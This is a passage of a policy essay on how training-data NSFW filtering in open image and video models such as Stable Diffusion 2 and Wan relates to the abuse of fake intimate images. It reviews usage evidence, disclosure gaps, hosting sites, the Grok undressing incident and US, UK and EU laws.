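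On Civitai, reported curation and sexual use are not clearly related. The developers of Wan and Mochi 1 both mention curation, but the two models are near opposite ends of the list. On Reddit, three of the four models with reported curation have very low figures, but so do two models without it. The measure is also unstable. LTX-Video is the most disproportionately sexual model on Civitai but among the least on Reddit, and another version of the paper puts Wan's Reddit figure at 1.39.

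Wan also dominates outside sexual content. It accounts for 94% of the NSFW videos on Civitai and 91% of the SFW ones, a ratio of only 1.04. As with Stable Diffusion, how much sexual content people make with a model depends heavily on how popular the model is for other uses.

Alibaba reported that it computed NSFW scores for all of Wan's training data and used them to filter out inappropriate content. It gave no threshold and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details of the filter. The same description would fit both Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, which had very different thresholds. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Alibaba's filter was not a strong safeguard, while Cui and colleagues point out that users can fine-tune Wan to produce sexual content regardless of what Alibaba removed. The same pattern of use could therefore result from a loose filter or from a strict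 one that users later overcame.

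## What this evidence means for rules on open image models

A company that releases a model's weights can't recall them, so a safeguard meant for every copy has to be in the weights at release. Filtering the training data is one of the few ways to do this, and the developer alone decides how strict the filter is.

Stability AI kept its strict setting for two weeks, then raised the threshold to 0.98. The complaint that prompted the change was reasonable, given the classifier's false positives. But the company could have chosen a threshold of 0.5, run a second classifier over the disputed images, or given the remaining pictures of people more weight in training, much as OpenAI had done for DALL-E 2. The change it made was simpler, and it did not say whether it had considered alternatives.

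The people who complained were users, who could put pressure on the company by going back to version 1. Most people at risk from fake intimate images did not use the model, so they had no similar way to do so. At the art site DeviantArt, by contrast, the people with something to lose were the site's own members. That same month, the site launched an image generator based on Stable Diffusion, with default settings that made members' art available for other companies' training data. Meyer reported that it reversed the default the same day after an outcry.

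A voluntary filter is therefore likely to last only as long as users tolerate it. That supports having some outside rule, but it is a poor reason to write a threshold into law. A legal limit of 0.1 on LAION's score would have made that classifier's bias against pictures of women part of the law. The limit would also have been meaningless for a developer using a different classifier, because its scores have a different scale.

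### Responsibility for foreseeable harm

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer shares responsibility for abuse if it trains a photorealistic model without effective NSFW filtering, adds no adequate protection afterwards and then releases the weights. In their view, such a developer foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced. Their argument is about video models, but most of their evidence comes from Stable Diffusion.

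The evidence that the harm was foreseeable is strong. Mostaque himself cited the risk to children when he defended the strict filter in November 2022. Reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, then rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. (These include other kinds of exploitation, such as guides to grooming.)

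The evidence is much less clear on how much of this harm a filter would have prevented. Sexual use of version 2 was low, but so was every other use, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a skilled person could quickly undo a filter's effects. A developer can be at fault for ignoring a known risk even if nobody can say how many cases a precaution would have stopped, but a lawmaker needs that number to weigh a rule's benefits against its drawbacks.

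Defenders of open release first object that filtering makes models worse. Their best example is version 2.0, though much of the damage there probably came from removing harmless images that the classifier had misjudged. A more accurate classifier would reduce this loss but not eliminate it, since even the best detectors that Creţu and colleagues tried wrongly flagged many harmless images.

Another objection is that nudity has a long history in art, and that a company should not decide what people may draw with a general tool. Mostaque replied that users could add nudity themselves by fine-tuning. But the harder that is, the stronger both the objection and the case for filtering become. A filter that users can undo in minutes barely hinders artists or abusers, while one that takes weeks to undo delays abuse but also shuts out many artists.

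The burden differs from person to person. An artist can spend a weekend training a model for figure drawing and share the result openly, while a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate is more likely to give up, at least until someone shares an adapter that works for both purposes. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make consensual sexual images as abusive ones.

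Standards of decency also vary, which is why Schramowski, Brack and colleagues prefer controls that each user can adjust. This objection is weaker for intimate images of real people, where the problem is the lack of consent rather than the nudity. A training filter can't detect consent. A nude that the subject chose to publish and one that a former partner stole may get the same punsafe score, so a developer has to remove both or keep both. Kamachee and colleagues cite research showing that some datasets used in open science contain nude images collected without consent. A filter keeps many of these out of training, which is a benefit regardless of what the model later generates.

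Some defenders accept that developers have duties but want clear limits on them. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or break into their systems. It was particularly concerned about open-source developers. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, summarises the underlying worry that liability for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies.

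The two positions are closer than they look. Kamachee and colleagues do not want to ban open models, which they credit with spreading power more widely and letting outsiders do safety research. They also concede that some precautions are harder for small developers and academics. The two sides still disagree about which precautions are enough, and the answer depends on evidence that developers mostly do not publish.

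### Models already in circulation

The objection most relevant to Stable Diffusion 2 is that a filter on a new model is pointless once an unfiltered one is freely available. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it on harm-reduction grounds, because a measure can be worth taking even if some people get around it. They expect safeguards to reduce how much explicit material people generate by accident, stop some unskilled misuse, and keep abusive tools from seeming normal. Safeguards also make it easier to use the law against people who deliberately remove them.

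The history before Stable Diffusion supports them. Software for undressing people in photographs had been spreading since about 2017, and skilled Photoshop users could make convincing fakes long before that. The new models available from August 2022 still mattered, because they made fakes quicker to produce and more realistic, and other people soon built simple services on top of them. By September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic intimate images were drawing more than 24 million visitors a month, according to an analysis by the research company Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

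But for version 2.0, the argument was largely right, because anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1. A filter might have had more effect in version 1, when people had no comparable open model to use instead.

This suggests that a filter matters most in the first open models that can do something new. Photorealistic video is a recent example. The Internet Watch Foundation reported finding 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. An increase that large means it found very few in 2024, so the ability to make them had mostly not spread by then.

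Older models also lose some of their appeal as better ones appear, as version 1.5 did after SDXL and Flux came out. If the best open models in a few years are filtered, people who want sexual images will have to use older models, which produce less realistic images, or fine-tune the new ones, which takes at least one skilled person. Neither obstacle would stop a determined group, but both would be easier to create if most developers filtered than if only one did.

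Kamachee and colleagues call the cat-out-of-the-bag argument a "pretext to race to the bottom", since every developer can point to another that took fewer precautions. Stability AI did not give this reason for loosening its filter, but it faced unusually direct competition from an unfiltered model because that model was its own.

### What developers could disclose

A rule could require developers to describe their filters without telling them how strict to be. The uncertainty about Stable Diffusion 2 shows which details matter:

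| Item | What Stability AI published for version 2 | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier and its version | The name of LAION's classifier, but no version | Which published error rates apply |
| The threshold in each phase of training | Thresholds with step counts, but the card for 2.1 contradicts itself | Whether the model is strictly or loosely filtered |
| The share of images removed at each threshold | Nothing | How much data the filter cost, and how much 2.1 regained |
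| Error rates, including by group | Nothing | How much sexual content remains, and whom the model sees less often |
| Test results before and after fine-tuning | Nothing | How long the filter delays someone who wants to undo it |

The first three items take a developer almost no extra work. A program that filters by score already compares each image with the threshold, so it can also count the images it removes. Counts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.98 would have shown whether Stability AI needed to raise the threshold as high as 0.98 to get most of its pictures of people back.

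Measuring error rates takes more work, because someone has to label a sample by hand. The sample should come from the developer's own training images, since the error rates Leu and colleagues measured varied widely between collections. It should also include images the filter misses, because the model learns from those.

Tests after fine-tuning are the most informative item to report for an open model. A prompt test shows what the model does as released, but much of the sexual content people make comes from modified copies. The developer could fine-tune the model on a fixed number of suitable images and report how often it then produces unwanted content. Creţu and colleagues needed only minutes for one such run, so the time required is not a good reason to skip the test. The results could guide abusers, but publishing the amount of computing and the success rate without the images or settings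 would keep most of the value and reveal little that would help them.

Kamachee and colleagues looked for this kind of information in the technical reports on ten popular open video models. They also wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX.

| Measure | Developers who reported it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| NSFW filtering of training data | 2 |
| Unlearning or similar protection after training | 0 |
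| Tests of what NSFW content the model can generate | 2 |
| The same tests after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release, with limited access first | 0 |
| A licence that mentions NCII | 5 |

The two developers that reported filtering are Alibaba, which gave it one sentence in its report on Wan, and the makers of CogVideoX, who mentioned an unspecified procedure in their email. The survey lists no NSFW filtering for Cosmos or Mochi 1, which the comparison of usage above counted as reporting some curation. Mochi 1 had the least sexual use of the nine models on Civitai, so excluding it leaves even less evidence that reported filtering goes with low sexual use. The survey covers only reports in English, although several developers are based in countries where English is not the main language.

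Stability AI therefore disclosed more about filtering in its 2022 model cards, despite their errors, than any of these ten developers did, and it has drawn more criticism as a result. Researchers can dispute its threshold of 0.98 because the company published it, but they can't dispute Alibaba's unpublished threshold. Kamachee and colleagues expect secrecy to sustain itself because a developer that volunteers details attracts scrutiny that its competitors avoid. Requiring all developers to disclose these details would remove that disadvantage.

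### Licences and hosting sites

Half of the ten video models have licences that forbid intimate images made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable for open weights, because the developer can't see who is breaking them. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections on such images, but the model was still disproportionately popular in the sexual forums they searched. A licence is more useful against a business that operates in public, and it can give a hosting site a reason to remove a modified model.

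Hosting sites can act after a release, when the developer no longer can. They can delete a modified model, hide it from searches or suspend the person who uploaded it. In May 2025, Civitai banned models that generate images of real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the people who make such images.

The ban was only partly effective, because users re-uploaded about 5,000 models to Hugging Face. If these are comparable with the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, about one in seven reappeared. That would be a substantial reduction, but users may well have saved the most popular models first, and others may circulate in places that nobody has counted.

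Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent, but the company has been slow to enforce it. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms common in abusive communities and found more than 29,000 models. Some of the terms are ordinary words, so many of these models could be harmless.

Hugging Face also hosts finished tools that run in a browser. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular ones for editing images, and seven of them undressed a woman in a photograph when asked in plain words. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Nine is a small sample, but these are the tools most people use.

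A visitor to a website can't switch off an output checker, so the usual excuse for leaving open models unmoderated does not apply here. The tool's creator or the host could check every finished picture. The test is therefore stronger evidence about missing moderation than about training data, although a base model that had never learned to depict nudity would also have been harder to misuse in this way.

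### Grok and the limits of closed models

A company that keeps its weights private can still fail to prevent abuse. In late December 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X, began using its image-editing feature on a large scale to undress people in photographs. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis that found 7,751 sexualised images from a single hour on 8 January 2026. Cui and colleagues collected about twice as many images from a section of 4chan over 41 days, though "sexualised" may include milder pictures than theirs. Köver reports that the victims on X included children.

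xAI had every control that a developer of open weights gives up. But it had deliberately allowed its video generator to produce sexual content, and the limits it placed on editing photographs of real people were too weak. X restricted some of the images after a backlash, while Grok could still make them, according to an NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Keeping a model closed makes it possible to correct a mistake, and the company still has to want to.

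The case also shows how poorly past usage predicts abuse. In November 2025, a few weeks before the surge, Kamachee and colleagues measured how prominent Grok's video generator was in sexual forums on Reddit compared with other forums. The ratio was 0.58, lower than for Wan or Stable Video Diffusion, so by this proxy Grok looked less worrying than the open models. A new editing feature, available to anyone on X with a photograph, then quickly led to the surge in abuse.

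Grok suggests that rules about training data should treat filtering as one safeguard among several. A company with good checks on its own servers may have less need for a strict filter. A developer that plans to release the weights cannot rely on such checks, so its choice of training data deserves more attention.

### Which laws reach a training-data choice

Few laws against intimate deepfakes deal with how a developer trains a model. Most apply to the person who makes or shares an image, or to the site that displays it.

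| Law | Who must comply | Does it reach the choice of training data? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish NCII, and online platforms | No |
| UK offence for CSAM image generators | People who make, possess or supply them | Only for tools made or adapted for that purpose |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers and providers of image generators | Possibly, if a court treats filtering as a reasonable safeguard |
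| EU duties for general-purpose models | Developers of such models | In part, by requiring a summary of the training data |
| EU ban on systems that generate NCII or CSAM | Those who offer or use such systems | Yes, as one possible safeguard |

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not prohibit developers from training a model on pornography and releasing the weights.

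The British offence comes from the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025. It covers image generators made or adapted to create CSAM and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It would not normally cover a general model trained on unfiltered data, but it would cover a version fine-tuned to create CSAM.

In November 2025 the government proposed an addition that would let authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether a model can produce such material. Creţu and colleagues had to use a harmless stand-in when they studied filtering. Under the proposal, an authorised developer could test directly whether its filter stops a model from combining children with sexual content.

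Arkansas goes further than the federal law. Since April 2025, its attorney general has been able to sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". The passage that Kamachee and colleagues quote doesn't define "reasonable". A developer of open weights could point to its training filter, and the state could answer that other people undo such filters in minutes.

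The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which cover an image generator only if it counts as general-purpose. They apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, according to the text annotated by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). One duty is to publish a summary of the training content, and open-source developers are not exempt from it. A developer can list LAION-5B as a source without disclosing which scores it excluded, so the summary need not show whether a model was filtered like 2.0 or like 2.1.

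The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids anyone to offer a system whose intended purpose is to generate CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general systems if the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. EU lawmakers agreed on the ban in May 2026 after the outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), and it has applied since 2 December.

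Training data bears on both conditions. The regulation lists a system's training among the things that can make abuse foreseeable, and it names "data cleaning" first among its examples of safeguards. It does not require data cleaning or set a threshold for it, so a provider could instead block prompts and check finished pictures. But the safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Stability AI's model cards would not demonstrate this, because they do not report how well the filter worked.

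Providers of open models have fewer ways to comply. Under the regulation, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that need no significant modification. Switching off an output safety checker takes only a small code change, so a checker alone would probably not be adequate for weights that anyone can download. That leaves measures that shape the weights themselves, chiefly data filtering and concept erasure. The regulation is more lenient about faults discovered after release. It requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and it mentions open-source releases as an example.

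Much will depend on whether fine-tuning counts as a significant modification. If it does, a filter as strict as the one for 2.0 might be enough, as long as the developer can show that it works on the released model. Training an adapter seems likely to count, since it changes what the model has learned. Installing an adapter someone else trained is harder to classify, because it takes a few minutes and no skill. If installing one does not count, almost any popular open model could fail the test, no matter what its developer removed from the training data.

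The rule on intimate images also requires an identifiable person. Version 1 could draw both celebrities and nudity without modification, so it would be an obvious problem if a company released it as a new product today. Version 2 was worse at drawing both. Neither version could draw a private individual from a name alone, so the risk for most people comes from adapters and photo-editing tools. The rule on CSAM covers fictional children too, and doesn't require an identifiable person. A developer that keeps both sexual images and pictures of children in its training data is therefore more exposed under that rule.

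According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model is treated as the provider of a new system and is liable for it. This partly meets what AlgorithmWatch had asked for. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems.

He also writes that private individuals may no longer use AI tools for this purpose. That is doubtful, because the ban on use applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a classmate appear nude in a photograph would then be subject to criminal law instead.

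National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The announcement does not name Hugging Face or Civitai among the companies and services questioned, although many of the models behind such apps are available there.

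It is also unclear whether the ban covers sharing weights alone, according to Alexandersson. The ban applies to AI systems, and weights need separate software to run. If sharing weights alone is not covered, the ban would apply to a company that offers Stable Diffusion through a website but might not apply to the developer that trained the model and chose the filter threshold. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.
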